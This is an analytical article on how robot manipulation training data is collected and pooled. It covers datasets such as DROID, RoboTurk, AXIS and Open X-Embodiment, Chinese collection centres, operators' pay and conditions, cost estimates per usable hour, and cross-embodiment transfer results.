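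Allshire and colleagues recorded **ABC-130K** at $8,000 stations, each with two arms and three cameras. Folding accounts for 883 hours, more than any other type of task, and the rest includes inserting plugs, sorting pills and tying shoelaces. White walls on three sides of each station reduced the variety of backgrounds but removed visual disturbances that would have made tests harder to compare. Many of the trained policies still worked outside the enclosure.

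### What the 3,500-hour project found

The design of the model mattered as much as any feature of the data. Allshire and colleagues compared three ways of connecting a vision-language model to the part that generates movements, training all three on the same internal dataset of 7,000 hours of demonstrations. They tested each design on three tasks, with 50 attempts per task. Average success rates were 0%, 3.6% and 32.8%, so testing only the worst design might have made the dataset seem useless.

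More pretraining data also helped. On four delicate tasks, including putting a pen into its cap, policies pretrained on the 7,000 hours did better than those pretrained on the 3,553 released hours, and both did better than policies trained on the target task alone.

Testing on the real robot is slow, so the team looked for faster substitutes. Validation loss, a standard measure of error on recordings held back from training, did not reliably predict success on the robot. The distance between the predicted actions and the operator's actions predicted it better, and scores in a simulated copy of the station did better still. Across 12 saved versions of the policies, simulated and real progress on the tasks had a correlation of 0.91. Those versions came from only three training setups, so part of the correlation may reflect that longer training improved both scores.

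The labels attached to recordings turned out to be useful. The team trained shirt-folding policies with and without an operator label in the instruction and tested each condition ten times:

| Training data | Style requested | Shirts completed |
|---|---|---|
| All operators, no labels | none | 4 of 10 |
| One skilled operator only | none | 2 of 10 |
| All operators, labelled | skilled operator | 8 of 10 |
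| All operators, labelled | slower operator | 5 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that it is better to label mediocre recordings and keep them than to throw them away. Labels for the stages of a task also helped. A policy without them, starting from a half-folded shirt, wrongly flattened the shirt again in 5 of 10 attempts. This never happened when a separate program supplied the current stage.

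For box folding, the team also collected human interventions in rounds of 1 to 1.5 hours. These corrections made up about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second, a sign that the policy needed less help. Training only on the corrections worked badly, partly because the team had recorded the original demonstrations inside the white walls and the corrections without them, so the policy could link its behaviour to the background instead of the box. A mix of 80% earlier data, 10% corrections and 10% from the rest of the new attempts worked better.

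### Why DROID has two sizes

Khazatsky and colleagues count 76,000 trajectories and 350 hours in DROID, but the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* gives about 95,000 trajectories and 500 hours. Most of the extra trajectories are probably failed attempts. Khazatsky and colleagues also released roughly 16,000 attempts that operators had marked as unsuccessful, but left them out of their count. Including them brings the total to about 92,000.

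The hours reported for DROID are harder to reconcile, ranging from 329 in the *MolmoAct2* version, which leaves out failures and long pauses, to 500 in the Qwen report. Successful episodes average about 17 seconds, so 16,000 failures of the same length would add 74 hours and bring the total to 424. To reach 500, the 19,000 additional trajectories in the Qwen figure would have to average 28 seconds. They could be that long if operators kept trying for a while before giving up. The Qwen figure may also be a mistake, since the report describes DROID's 86 tasks as 86 environments.

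The reported sizes of other datasets also depend on what is counted. The makers of RH20T, a 2023 dataset, reported 110,000 trajectories because they counted each camera's recording separately. Khazatsky and colleagues counted each attempt once and got 13,000. The 2026 survey by Ye and colleagues still lists the higher number.

Measures of variety depend even more on definitions. BridgeData V2's makers count 13 skills in it, treating opening and closing a drawer as one skill, while DROID's method of counting different verbs gives 82 tasks. DROID's software logged a new scene whenever an operator reported moving the robot or a camera, which produced 2,080 scenes. The DROID team then merged near-duplicates, leaving 564. Comparisons between datasets are therefore most reliable when one team has applied the same rule to all of them.

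### Episodes per robot per day

Dividing a dataset by the robots and days that produced it gives a rough measure of yield. With 21 working days a month, the calculation for RT-1 is

130,000 ÷ (13 robots × 17 months × 21 days) ≈ 28 episodes per robot per working day

and for DROID it is

76,000 ÷ (18 robots × 12 months × 21 days) ≈ 17 episodes per robot per working day

Adding DROID's failures raises its figure to about 20. These numbers are very low: DROID's 350 hours come to less than five minutes of successful recording per robot per working day. By the same calculation, each of QT-Opt's autonomous arms made nearly 1,000 grasp attempts per working day, though the task was much simpler.

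The speed of the robots can explain only a small part of this. Even if each RT-1 episode took two minutes including preparation, 28 of them would fill less than an hour. The calculation also assumes that every robot was available for the whole period, which is unlikely. The RT-1 robots also ran thousands of policy tests, and DROID's operators worked in research laboratories, where they presumably had other work. For each new scene, DROID's operators also had to move the desk and recalibrate the cameras, which took time but made the dataset more varied.

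Data collection could therefore grow a lot without faster robots. At DROID's rate of about 19 hours per robot per year, recording the 3,553 hours of ABC-130K would take 183 robots a full year. A station that recorded six hours a day for 250 days would produce 1,500 hours, so three stations could record the same amount in a year. Allshire and colleagues released timestamps and anonymous operator numbers with their data, so researchers can calculate operators' output much more precisely than by dividing totals by months.

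### What the policy tests can establish

RT-1 and DROID used real robots and some unfamiliar conditions to test policies trained on their data. These tests are good evidence that the policies can succeed in the conditions tested. They are much weaker evidence that the teams chose the best way to collect data in the time they had, because that depends on what the same effort would have produced with another interface, other scenes or less supervision.

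Training on DROID data helped more than training on Open X-Embodiment data in tests by Khazatsky and colleagues, but the reason is unclear. Every test used the DROID robot setup, while Open X-Embodiment pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. DROID may have helped more because its scenes were more varied, or simply because its arm and cameras matched those in the tests.

A second experiment in the same paper separates these explanations better. Khazatsky and colleagues compared 7,362 demonstrations from just 20 scenes with 7,362 drawn at random from the whole dataset. The robot setup was the same, and the more varied set produced better policies in unfamiliar conditions. This is good evidence for moving the robot often, but it doesn't show whether the benefit was worth the recording time lost to moving. A team that stayed in 20 scenes could have collected more demonstrations in the same number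 of working days.

To settle that question, researchers would have to give two groups the same robots, staff and time, have each collect data in a different way, and train the same model separately on each dataset. None of the tests described here did this to compare choices of scenes or to compare VR controllers with leader arms.

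## Collection centres and paid crowds

DROID's operators worked in the same rooms as their robots. With operators working over the internet, the project could have hired more people, in places with lower wages, and used the robots for more of the day. Researchers at Stanford University tested remote operation in 2018, and a few companies now use it. Most of the largest centres in press reports are in China, where the operator usually stands next to the robot.

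### RoboTurk: controlling an arm by phone

*RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) let people control a simulated robot arm with an iPhone. The user watches the arm in a web browser, and the gripper follows the phone's movements. The phone vibrates when the arm touches something. Each user gets a separate simulated arm on a remote server, so only computing power limits how many people can work at once.

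Eight students used four devices to sort objects into bins. They took 79 seconds on average with a VR controller, 90 with a phone, 113 with a 3D mouse (a kind of joystick) and 151 with a keyboard. The difference between the phone and the VR controller was small enough to be due to chance, and far more people own a phone than a VR controller.

Remote contractors then recorded 3,224 demonstrations in 22 hours of system use. The 2,218 successful ones last 137.5 hours in total, so on average more than six people must have been working at once. The demonstrations also helped reinforcement learning on a simplified task, putting a can in its bin. The score was 0 out of 1,000 without demonstrations, 385 with 100 and 641 with 1,000, though results varied widely between runs.

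Users in California took 24 and 28 seconds longer on two tasks when they worked through a server in China instead of one in Oregon, a slowdown of around 30% for a task that takes about 90 seconds. In a controlled test, raising the one-way network delay from 20 to 120 milliseconds, roughly the delay of a link across the Pacific, had no statistically significant effect on completion times. The controlled test therefore seems to have understated the effect of distance.

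A year later, Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, connected the system to three real arms. Only one person could use each arm at a time, so others waited in a queue. The phone app checked that users held the phone correctly and moved it slowly, and staff watched the robots in case something went wrong. In one week, 54 people recorded 2,144 demonstrations totalling 111 hours. They searched a cluttered bin for objects, stacked cups and bowls into towers, and laid clothes and towels flat.

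That is 5.3 hours per arm per day, compared with less than five minutes of successful recording per robot per working day for DROID. The queue evidently kept the arms busy, although one week is a short test. The queue could not raise output further, because there were 18 users for every arm and someone still had to reset the scene by hand.

Mandlekar and colleagues tried behaviour cloning on all the laundry demonstrations, but it failed, which they attribute to people doing the task in many different ways. They had some success using only the segments in which the arm moves to a corner of the towel and lifts it. Newer methods might do better, since Allshire and colleagues got useful results from different operators' recordings by labelling each one with its operator.

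### AXIS: a crowd without robots

*AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) returned to simulation with a much larger crowd. The simulation runs in each contributor's web browser, and the contributor controls the arm with a keyboard, mouse or gamepad. Software generates new tasks from written instructions and checks whether each attempt succeeded. The dataset has 50,129 episodes of 207 tasks from a community of over 70,000 contributors. That is less than one published episode per person, compared with about 40 in the 2019 RoboTurk data, so most contributors probably had little practice.

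The recordings need a lot of cleaning. The browser may store only 6 to 8 steps a second, and the motion is jerky. Software cuts out pauses, smooths the movement and fills in steps to reach 20 a second. In a set that Zhao and colleagues replayed, all the recordings completed the task before this processing and 86% did afterwards. A more realistic simulator then renders the movements with varied lighting, textures and camera positions.

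The team tested the data by further training π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, on AXIS before the usual training for a simulated benchmark. The success rate rose from 83.9% without AXIS to 84.7% with a quarter of the data, 85.7% with half and 88.8% with all of it. Using the same number of demonstrations from another simulated dataset, RoboCasa365, cut the rate to 57.5%. Such a large drop suggests that RoboCasa365 matches the benchmark poorly, so the comparison is weak evidence that crowd data is better.

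AXIS avoids the queue, the manual resets and the cost of buying and repairing robots, but its data lacks real friction, cloth and sensor noise. Zhao and colleagues call the transfer from simulation to real robots an open challenge. They show example runs of a real arm grasping objects and picking them up and placing them, but give no success rates. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a larger attempt at this transfer by the Allen Institute for AI, which used programs to generate 5,704 hours of simulated trajectories. The resulting policy could, for example, put an apple on a plate with a real robot, but the researchers left cloth, rope and tight insertions for later work. Firms now pay people to operate real robots for these tasks, among others.

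### The collection centres

The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics has more than 150 robots on nearly 6,000 square metres, with over 30 mock settings such as homes, shops and factories. The centre says it has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside clients and that more than 95% of its data meets the required standard, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

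This is a modest total for so many robots. At three and a half usable hours per robot per day, 150 robots could record 30,000 hours in 57 working days. The centre may have started with fewer robots, and it uses some of its capacity for its own projects, including RoboMIND, an open dataset of more than 300,000 two-armed trajectories. Even so, the number of robots at a centre is a poor guide to how much data it delivers.

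Another centre, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, covers 10,000 square metres and has 16 full-scale settings, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). It has 200 trainers for 100 humanoid robots, the trade site All About Industries reports, citing China Daily. Even one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data, according to Zhu Kai, a training-centre manager quoted in The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. The Fujian Provincial Government (2026) announced that the company Joyful Embodied plans a centre in the province where each robot will work 24 hours a day. Teleoperating a robot around the clock would take at least three shifts of operators.

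The number of centres in China seems to be growing quickly. eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* reports over 40 state-backed centres at the end of 2025, 24 of them fully running. Zhang reports more than 70 in operation by the end of June 2026, and another 46 planned or under construction. The two counts may not use the same definition of a centre.

Nearly all these figures come from companies or local governments, which have reasons to present the centres as a success. The centres also buy robots. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, lists training centres among the main users of the 12,800 humanoids that China produced in 2025. A centre can therefore support the local robot industry even if its data is of little use.

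The figures also count hours that a centre recorded or a client accepted, whether or not they improved a policy. RoboTurk's 111 hours included many completed tasks, but training on the full laundry set still failed. To show that their data helps, the centres would have to publish tests of policies trained with and without it.

### The operators' working day

Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day making two robot arms pour the same cup of coffee at Encord, a San Francisco startup that sells robot data. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, a June 2026 Los Angeles Times story published in the Miami Herald, describes his routine. The arms pick up the pot, fill the mug and put the pot back. Flores pours the coffee back into the pot by hand and repeats the task hundreds of times. If coffee spills, he deletes the recording. He moves the mug or changes what is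 on the counter to add variety. Other Encord operators sort cutlery, open refrigerators or plug cables into a copy of a data-centre rack.

Deleting failures keeps a policy from copying the spills, but it also leaves the policy without any example of how to recover from one.

A trainer at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center gets about three and a half hours of usable data from an eight-hour day, according to the state news service Xinhua Silk Road. Correcting movements and repeating attempts take up the rest. An operator in Beijing says in TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, a set of five interviews from October 2026, that 200 recordings of an easy task take an afternoon, but a hard task, such as stuffing a pillow into its case, can take a week. The operator works from 9:30 to 18:30, with a 15-minute break after every 45 minutes, and loses time when a cable comes loose or the network fails.

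The same operator noticed that the trained robots had picked up operators' habits. This operator sometimes closed the gripper on nothing, and the robot's gripper later twitched in the same way. Some colleagues held their hands too high at the start of a recording, and the robot learned to start too high.

Most Chinese pay figures are for workers who record their own movements without a robot, but teleoperators probably have similar shifts and quotas. A student in Shanxi did housework with a gripper in each hand six days a week, earning 120 yuan (about $18) for an eight-hour day shift and 135 yuan for a night shift. The company expected at least three hours of accepted recordings a day and a pass rate of 85%. The student quit after a month because the pay did not make up for the repetition and the sore shoulders, wrists and neck, and told TMTPost that many colleagues had left within two weeks.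 A manager in Jiangsu said some of the team had left because headsets made them dizzy. The team also lost several hundred hours of recordings because of one wrong setting.

Full-time collectors in a large Chinese city can earn about 250 yuan a day, with deductions if they record less than three valid hours, according to the Chinese business article *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场* (Gao, 2026). In the United States, the robot maker Figure advertises teleoperation jobs at $25–35 an hour and its competitor 1X at $22–31, according to the blog Live in the Future.

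This wage gap is a strong reason to return to remote control, as in RoboTurk. Tutor Intelligence has 100 robots in Watertown, Massachusetts, and operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines. The Miami Herald reports that Encord plans a teleoperation centre in California and may later move the work to cheaper places.

### Recording in real homes

Encord's test site includes a furnished copy of an American home. It is always available and easy to reset, but it has one layout and only the clutter that staff put there. The alternative is to record in people's homes. The HIW-500 dataset contains 500 hours recorded in 12 homes, an average of 42 hours per home. DROID averages only 37 minutes per scene, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a home contains many scenes. Twelve homes is a small sample of the ways people arrange their kitchens and cupboards. Testing a policy in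 an unfamiliar home would also mean leaving some of the 12 out of training.

At three and a half usable hours a day, one robot would need 12 working days to record 42 hours, and few households would want a robot and its operator around for that long without getting something in return. Understanding AI describes how the startup Shift offered New Yorkers free cleaning by workers with cameras in their caps. Some households pay for the robot's visit instead. The news site Rest of World reported that a Chinese homeowner paid 149 yuan (about $22) for a three-hour session in which a robot from X Square Robot practised folding clothes and arranging shoes.

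Recording in homes also creates a privacy problem. A robot's cameras film whatever is in front of them, including letters, medicines, family photographs and children. A careful collector would need consent from everyone who lives in the home, a way to stop recording when visitors arrive, and a check of the images before selling or publishing them. If the robot is controlled remotely, the operator also sees the home live. When the cleaning service Gatsby sent a robot into a home in San Francisco, the person controlling it was in Mexico.

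Workplaces can be just as hard for data collectors to enter. A data supplier in Dongguan told Rest of World that some factory owners fear that collecting data will slow their workers down. The supplier pays the factories for the data and tells them that trained robots will one day work there.

### What a usable hour costs

The wage, the price of the robot and the share of rejected work are enough for a rough estimate:

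cost per usable hour = (hourly wage + robot price ÷ robot's working hours) ÷ (usable share of paid time × pass rate)

The table applies this to a Chinese centre with a humanoid and to an American station with two robot arms, converting currency at 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Assumption | Chinese humanoid | American two-arm station | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $4.60 | $30 | 250 yuan per eight-hour day; middle of US job advertisements |
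| Robot price | $44,100 | $8,000 | 300,000 yuan, a guess within Gao's "several hundred thousand"; Allshire and colleagues' station |
| Robot's working hours | 6,000 | 6,000 | assumed: 3 years × 250 days × 8 hours |
| Robot cost per hour | $7.35 | $1.33 | price ÷ working hours |
| Usable share of paid time | 44% | 44% | Hubei trainer: 3.5 of 8 hours |
| Pass rate at final inspection | 95% | 95% | Beijing Innovation Center |
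| **Cost per usable hour** | **$29** | **$75** | |

Wages make up 96% of the American cost before rejections, so cheaper labour would lower it substantially. An operator abroad at $5 an hour would cut the estimate to about $15, although network delay would probably reduce the number of tasks completed each hour. In the Chinese case, the robot costs more than the operator, so the number of shifts matters more. The cost falls to about $20 if Shijingshan's two trainers per robot work separate shifts and the robot still lasts three years, but rises to about $40 if the trainers work at the same time.

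The estimate leaves out rent, repairs, supervisors, software, labelling and employers' taxes. These costs and profit help explain why Encord can charge up to $1,000 an hour, 13 times the American estimate, though the typical price may be much lower. At $75 an hour, the operators and robots for all 3,553 hours of ABC-130K would cost about $270,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

The usable share is the weakest assumption because it is based on one trainer's working day. Halving it would double both estimates. Gao reports that 30–50% of recordings are typically usable across the industry and that one firm reached about 80% with three stages of checks, but these figures mainly describe recordings of people without robots. In the table, "usable" means only that a recording passed inspection. If a policy learned something new from one accepted hour in four, a useful hour would cost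 about $115 in the Chinese case and $300 in the American one.

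## Pooling data across laboratories and robot bodies

By the late 2010s, many laboratories had each recorded thousands of trajectories, usually with one type of robot in one room. Combining these recordings costs far less than making the same number again. *Cross-embodiment training* means training one policy on data from several robot bodies. Experiments since 2019 have found that data from other robots can improve a policy (*positive transfer*) or make it worse (*negative transfer*).

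### Why recordings from two robots do not add up

Suppose two laboratories each record an arm pushing a cup 10 cm to the right in one second. One arm has six joints and the other has seven, so the joint angles in the two files have little in common. If one laboratory stores actions 5 times a second and the other 50 times, one file contains 5 movements of 2 cm and the other 50 movements of 2 mm. "Right" may be the x direction in one file and the y direction in the other, because the robots face different ways. One file may store target positions and the other velocities. The cameras are in different places, so the images look different too.

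Recordings from the same model of robot can also be inconsistent. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, which combines nine open robot datasets, reports that some datasets use different joint-angle conventions for identical robots. The Qwen team also checked whether each robot's movements followed its recorded commands. In one group of UR arm recordings from the RoboMIND dataset, 81% of episodes failed this check, and the team discarded them.

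### Putting different robots into one format

Pooling usually starts with describing what the gripper does and ignoring the joints. The seven-number gripper action in BridgeData V2 works for an arm with any number of joints, because inverse kinematics computes the joint angles.

*Normalisation* then puts the numbers on a common scale. The Qwen team's version is

x′ = 2 (x − q₁) ÷ (q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

where 1% of a robot's values for that number lie below q₁ and 99% lie below q₉₉. If one robot's sideways steps range from −4 to 4 cm and another's from −4 to 4 mm, then a step of 2 cm on the first and a step of 2 mm on the second both become 0.5. When the policy runs, software reverses the calculation for the robot in use.

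Robots also need different quantities of numbers. A two-armed robot on wheels needs more than a single arm, so Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, made every action 18 numbers long, enough for two six-joint arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso that goes up and down. A single UR5e arm uses 7 of these, and zeros fill the other 11. The Qwen format has 80 places, each with a fixed meaning, so the left arm's joints never share a place with another robot's wheels. A mask m, which is 1 for places the robot uses and 0 for the rest, keeps the padding out of the training error:

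error = Σ mⱼ (predictedⱼ − targetⱼ)² ÷ Σ mⱼ

Another approach is to give each type of robot its own small output part on top of a shared network. The shared network learns from all the data, while each output part learns only from its own robot, so different robots don't have to share one format. However, a new robot needs a new output part, which starts untrained. The Qwen model instead uses one output part for all robots. It identifies the body from the robot's name, which is added to the written instruction, and from a learned code for the type of arm.

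None of this settles which way is "right". The Qwen team therefore describes each gripper movement relative to a camera:

Δ(camera) = R Δ(gripper)

where R is the rotation between the gripper's axes and the camera's. Two movements that look alike in the picture then have similar numbers, whichever way the robots face. This works only if the laboratory has measured where its cameras are.

Large datasets can still dominate training over small ones. In π0, each time step is one training example, so an hour recorded at 50 steps a second supplies ten times as many examples as an hour recorded at 5. Black and colleagues weight each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of examples, so a combination with 100 times as many examples gets only about 7 times the weight.

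### RoboNet: seven robots at four institutions

*RoboNet* (Dasari, Ebert and colleagues, 2019), an early test of pooling, combined about 162,000 trajectories from seven types of robot, 104,400 of them newly recorded. Robot arms collected the new trajectories autonomously, moving at random among objects that people changed from time to time.

The team trained a world model on the recordings. To push a cup to a chosen spot, the robot compared many possible movements and picked the one whose predicted video showed the cup ending up closest to that spot. For each test, the team left out one robot's data, trained the model on the rest, and then trained it further on 300 or 400 trajectories from that robot.

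| Test robot | Few own trajectories | Many own trajectories | Pool plus few own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuka | 10% (400) | 30% (1,800) | 40% (400) |
| Franka | 20% (400) | 35% (8,000) | 40% (400) |
| Baxter | 33% (300) | – | 58% (300) |

Pooling helped all three robots, but Baxter's success rate rose further, to 83%, when the team replaced the pool with data from just one other robot, the similar-looking Sawyer. Adding the other robots' data to Sawyer's had therefore lowered Baxter's success rate. The percentages suggest only about a dozen attempts per condition, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

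Dasari and colleagues suspect that their networks, with at most 75 million parameters, were too small. The networks predicted even their training videos poorly, which suggests that they could not fit such varied data.

### Open X-Embodiment and the RT-X models

Four years later, *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. The collection has over a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, and most of the skills involve picking things up and putting them down. According to Davison's IBM article, *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers, says the collection came together within a few months and totals about 2,000 hours. That averages about 7 seconds per trajectory.

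O'Neill and colleagues converted actions to the seven gripper numbers and normalised each dataset, but they kept each dataset's axis directions and let actions represent positions in some datasets and velocities in others. The same action could therefore produce very different movements on different robots.

Open X-Embodiment trained two models on the data available at the time, which came from nine types of robot. RT-1-X has the same 35-million-parameter network as RT-1. RT-2-X has 55 billion parameters and builds on a model already trained on images and text from the web. The models were tested in 3,600 attempts on six robots.

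Laboratories with little data gained the most. On five small datasets, RT-1-X's average success rate was 50% higher than that of RT-1 trained on each dataset separately. The two models have the same architecture, so the gain came from the pooled data. On four of the five datasets, RT-1-X also beat the method that the dataset's creators had used.

The results were different for robots that already had large datasets:

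| Test | RT-1, own data only | RT-1-X, pooled | RT-2-X, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Training on pooled data made the small network perform worse in all three tests. RT-2-X, which had about 1,600 times as many parameters, avoided this drop but clearly outperformed the RT-1 trained on a single dataset only at Stanford.

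A fairer comparison is between RT-2-X and RT-2, a model of the same size trained only on the Google robot's data. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-2-X 61%, so the other robots' data made little difference. The team then tested the Google robot on skills that appeared only in the WidowX recordings. RT-2 succeeded 27% of the time and RT-2-X 76%. When RT-2-X was trained without the WidowX recordings, its success rate fell to 43%, which is good evidence that the skills transferred from one robot to the other.

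The transfer also depended on pretraining with web data. A 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2-X scored 49% on these skills when it started from a web-trained model, but 0% when it was trained from scratch on the robot data.

### π0 and π0.7: from mixed data to folded shirts

Black and colleagues trained π0 on a much larger collection, about 10,000 hours of their company's demonstrations plus open datasets. The company's recordings cover 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, and tasks such as clearing a table involve many different objects and movements.

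For comparison, the team trained OpenVLA, an existing model with 7 billion parameters, on the full mixture and on the UR5e recordings alone. The UR5e-only version did better on UR5e tasks, so the extra data had hurt OpenVLA's performance on them. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, which Black and colleagues think is poorly suited to fast, delicate work. π0, which predicts 50 actions at once, did far better than either version of OpenVLA after training on the full mixture. But the team did not report results for a π0 trained on UR5e data alone, so the test doesn't show how much the other robots' data contributed to π0's performance.

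Pretraining also helped π0 learn new tasks. The pretrained model often did better than the same model trained only on the new task's demonstrations, sometimes scoring twice as high. The gains were larger for tasks that resembled the pretraining data.

The clearest case of a difficult skill transferring between robot bodies is in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The team recorded laundry folding mostly on a light two-armed robot. They recorded none on their pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier industrial machines, though the training data did include those arms doing other tasks. When π0.7 controlled the UR5e arms to fold a shirt, it succeeded 80% of the time.

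For comparison, ten experienced teleoperators tried to fold shirts with the same arms. They had 375 hours of practice on average, but none had folded a shirt with this robot before.

| | Success | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |
| Teleoperators, first attempts | 80.6% | 90.9% |

When recording data on the light robot, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 lowered the UR5e's gripper vertically, which suits the larger arms better. A second model repeatedly supplied the policy with generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which improved folding considerably.

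The human operators are a demanding baseline, although they would presumably have improved with practice. The evaluation lacks a policy trained on folding demonstrations from the UR5e itself, which would show how much the change of body reduced performance. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks.

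Mixing data of different quality also causes problems. Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry demonstrations by speed and neatness, then trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. Without quality labels, adding the worse demonstrations could lower performance. When the training data included labels for speed, quality and mistakes, performance kept rising as the dataset grew. Labels also helped in Allshire and colleagues' shirt-folding tests.

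### Qwen-RobotManip: does alignment make more data useful?

The Qwen team tested alignment directly. They trained models on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of a pooled dataset, using three action formats:

- each robot's numbers in their original order, with zeros at the end
- a fixed place for each kind of number
- fixed places, with gripper movements described relative to a camera

The test covered 154 tasks that were absent from training, across 15 types of robot. With either aligned format, prediction error fell steadily as the data grew, but with the unaligned format, the error for gripper movements was much higher and changed erratically.

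The team then trained each model further on a simulated robot in plain scenes and tested it in cluttered scenes with changed lighting, backgrounds and table heights. Success rose steadily with more pretraining data only with the camera-relative format, reaching 56.6% with the full dataset. In the plain scenes, more pretraining data made no clear difference with any format. A laboratory that tests a policy only in familiar conditions could therefore miss the benefit of pooled data.

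In a smaller test on real robots, the Qwen team trained a model on 6,000 demonstrations from one two-armed robot and 130 from another, made by ARX, then tested the ARX robot on four tasks that its own demonstrations didn't cover. With full alignment, it succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 when the team removed the camera-relative format and 3 when they removed the fixed places, differences too large to be luck.

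Alignment does not make all bodies equivalent. In another simulated test, the team trained the model further on an AgileX robot only, then ran it on three others:

| Robot | Camera-relative actions | Joint angles |
|---|---|---|
| AgileX | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| ARX-X5 | 42.9% | 37.6% |
| UR5 | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Franka | 5.9% | 1.8% |

The ARX arm is the most similar to AgileX's, while the Franka, which has a seventh joint and a longer reach, is the least similar. Ai and colleagues controlled their UR5e arms through joint angles because they had found no noticeable benefit from gripper commands in earlier models. The two results are compatible if a model can learn a robot's joints from recordings of other tasks, as π0.7 could. The last stage of the Qwen model's training used only AgileX data.

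The full Qwen training set contains about 38,100 hours of data, but fewer than 8,000 come from real robots. About 24,800 hours are synthetic, made by replacing human hands in video with 15 simulated robots. Showing the same human action with different robots adds variety in robot bodies, but it doesn't add new tasks or places. The rest of the set is simulation and human recordings.

### What an hour from another robot is worth

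Dasari and colleagues report that pooling beat training on the target robot's data alone, even with 4 to 20 times as much of it. That range counts only the target robot's own trajectories and leaves out the pool. It fairly measures what one laboratory saves when it gets the pool free, but it does not mean that pooling multiplied the total stock of data by 4 to 20.

An exchange rate has to include the pool. Suppose a laboratory has N trajectories of its own and P from other robots, and would need N\* of its own to do equally well without the pool. Each pooled trajectory is then worth

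r = (N\* − N) ÷ P

trajectories of its own. In the Franka test, N was 400 and N\* was at least 8,000. P was somewhere between 93,000 and 149,000, since it is unclear whether the team included the Google robot's data. One Franka trajectory was therefore worth at most about 12 to 20 pooled ones. The same calculation for the Kuka gives at most 70 to 110, mainly because the team had only 1,800 Kuka trajectories for comparison. The true rates could be better, because pooling won both comparisons, but the tests were small and the pooled data consisted of random movements.

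No single rate could apply to every case. The rate r was about zero for the Google robot on unfamiliar objects and surroundings, and negative when the extra robots lowered Baxter's success rate or when the full mixture made OpenVLA worse. For shirt folding on the UR5e, pooled data supplied a skill that was absent from the robot's own recordings, and more UR5e recordings of other tasks would probably not have supplied it.

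Similarity between robots matters too, and may be why DROID helped its makers' policies more than Open X-Embodiment did.

Measuring r properly would require training the same model on many combinations of N and P, both measured in hours of demonstrations, and testing every trained version on the same tasks. RoboNet comes closest, with two amounts of the robot's own data for two robots. The π0.7 and Qwen experiments show that transfer happens and what helps it, but they do not measure how many hours of recording it saves.

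Later users have been selective about pooled data. The Qwen team kept three of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment, about 600 of its roughly 2,000 hours, and Black and colleagues also used a subset. The total hours in public datasets therefore overstate how much data a careful team would use.

### The largest collections are private

University laboratories have been willing to share data. Pertsch told Davison that everyone asked to contribute to Open X-Embodiment was excited to do so. Companies that pay for their recordings have less reason to give them to competitors. The private demonstrations used to train π0 last about five times as long as all of Open X-Embodiment, and open datasets made up only 9.1% of π0's training mixture. Scale AI, a data supplier, says it collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in one year, though this may include data from sources other than robot arms.

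Outsiders can sometimes use a model trained on private data without getting the data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service through which other firms upload demonstrations, adapt the company's latest models and run them over the internet. One robot maker, Almond, took four days to get a two-armed robot to remove rough edges from parts used to build that same robot. But customers cannot retrain the original model without one robot's recordings, so they cannot repeat the kind of test that showed the Google robot's new skills came from the WidowX data.

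The Qwen team used no private robot recordings, yet its model succeeded in 45% of attempts on a benchmark of 30 real tasks across four robots, compared with 18% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The models differ in design as well as data, and π0.5 is older than π0.7, so the result doesn't show that the open collection is better. But it suggests that a team without its own robot fleet can train a competitive model by cleaning and aligning data that others have published.

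## Recording people instead of robots

Every hour of data in a pooled robot dataset still had to be recorded on a robot, and teleoperated robots are slow. Generalist, a company whose main dataset comes from people wearing sensors, attributes this to delay, poor visibility and the lack of force feedback. People using their own hands have none of these problems, and they don't need an $8,000 station. Some collectors have therefore begun to put the sensors on people and use software to produce the robot commands afterwards.

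### A gripper with a handle

Chi, Xu and colleagues built the best-known device of this kind, usually called UMI, for *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024). It is a 3D-printed robot gripper with a handle. The person squeezes a trigger to close the two fingers, and a wide-angle camera on the gripper films what the fingers touch. The robot that later does the task has matching fingers and a camera in the same position, so its images look much like the recordings.

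The camera's path supplies the actions. Software follows fixed points in the video, combines them with readings from a motion sensor, and works out the gripper's *pose* T (its position and rotation) at every moment. It then expresses each later pose relative to the current one:

aᵢ = Tₜ⁻¹ Tₜ₊ᵢ

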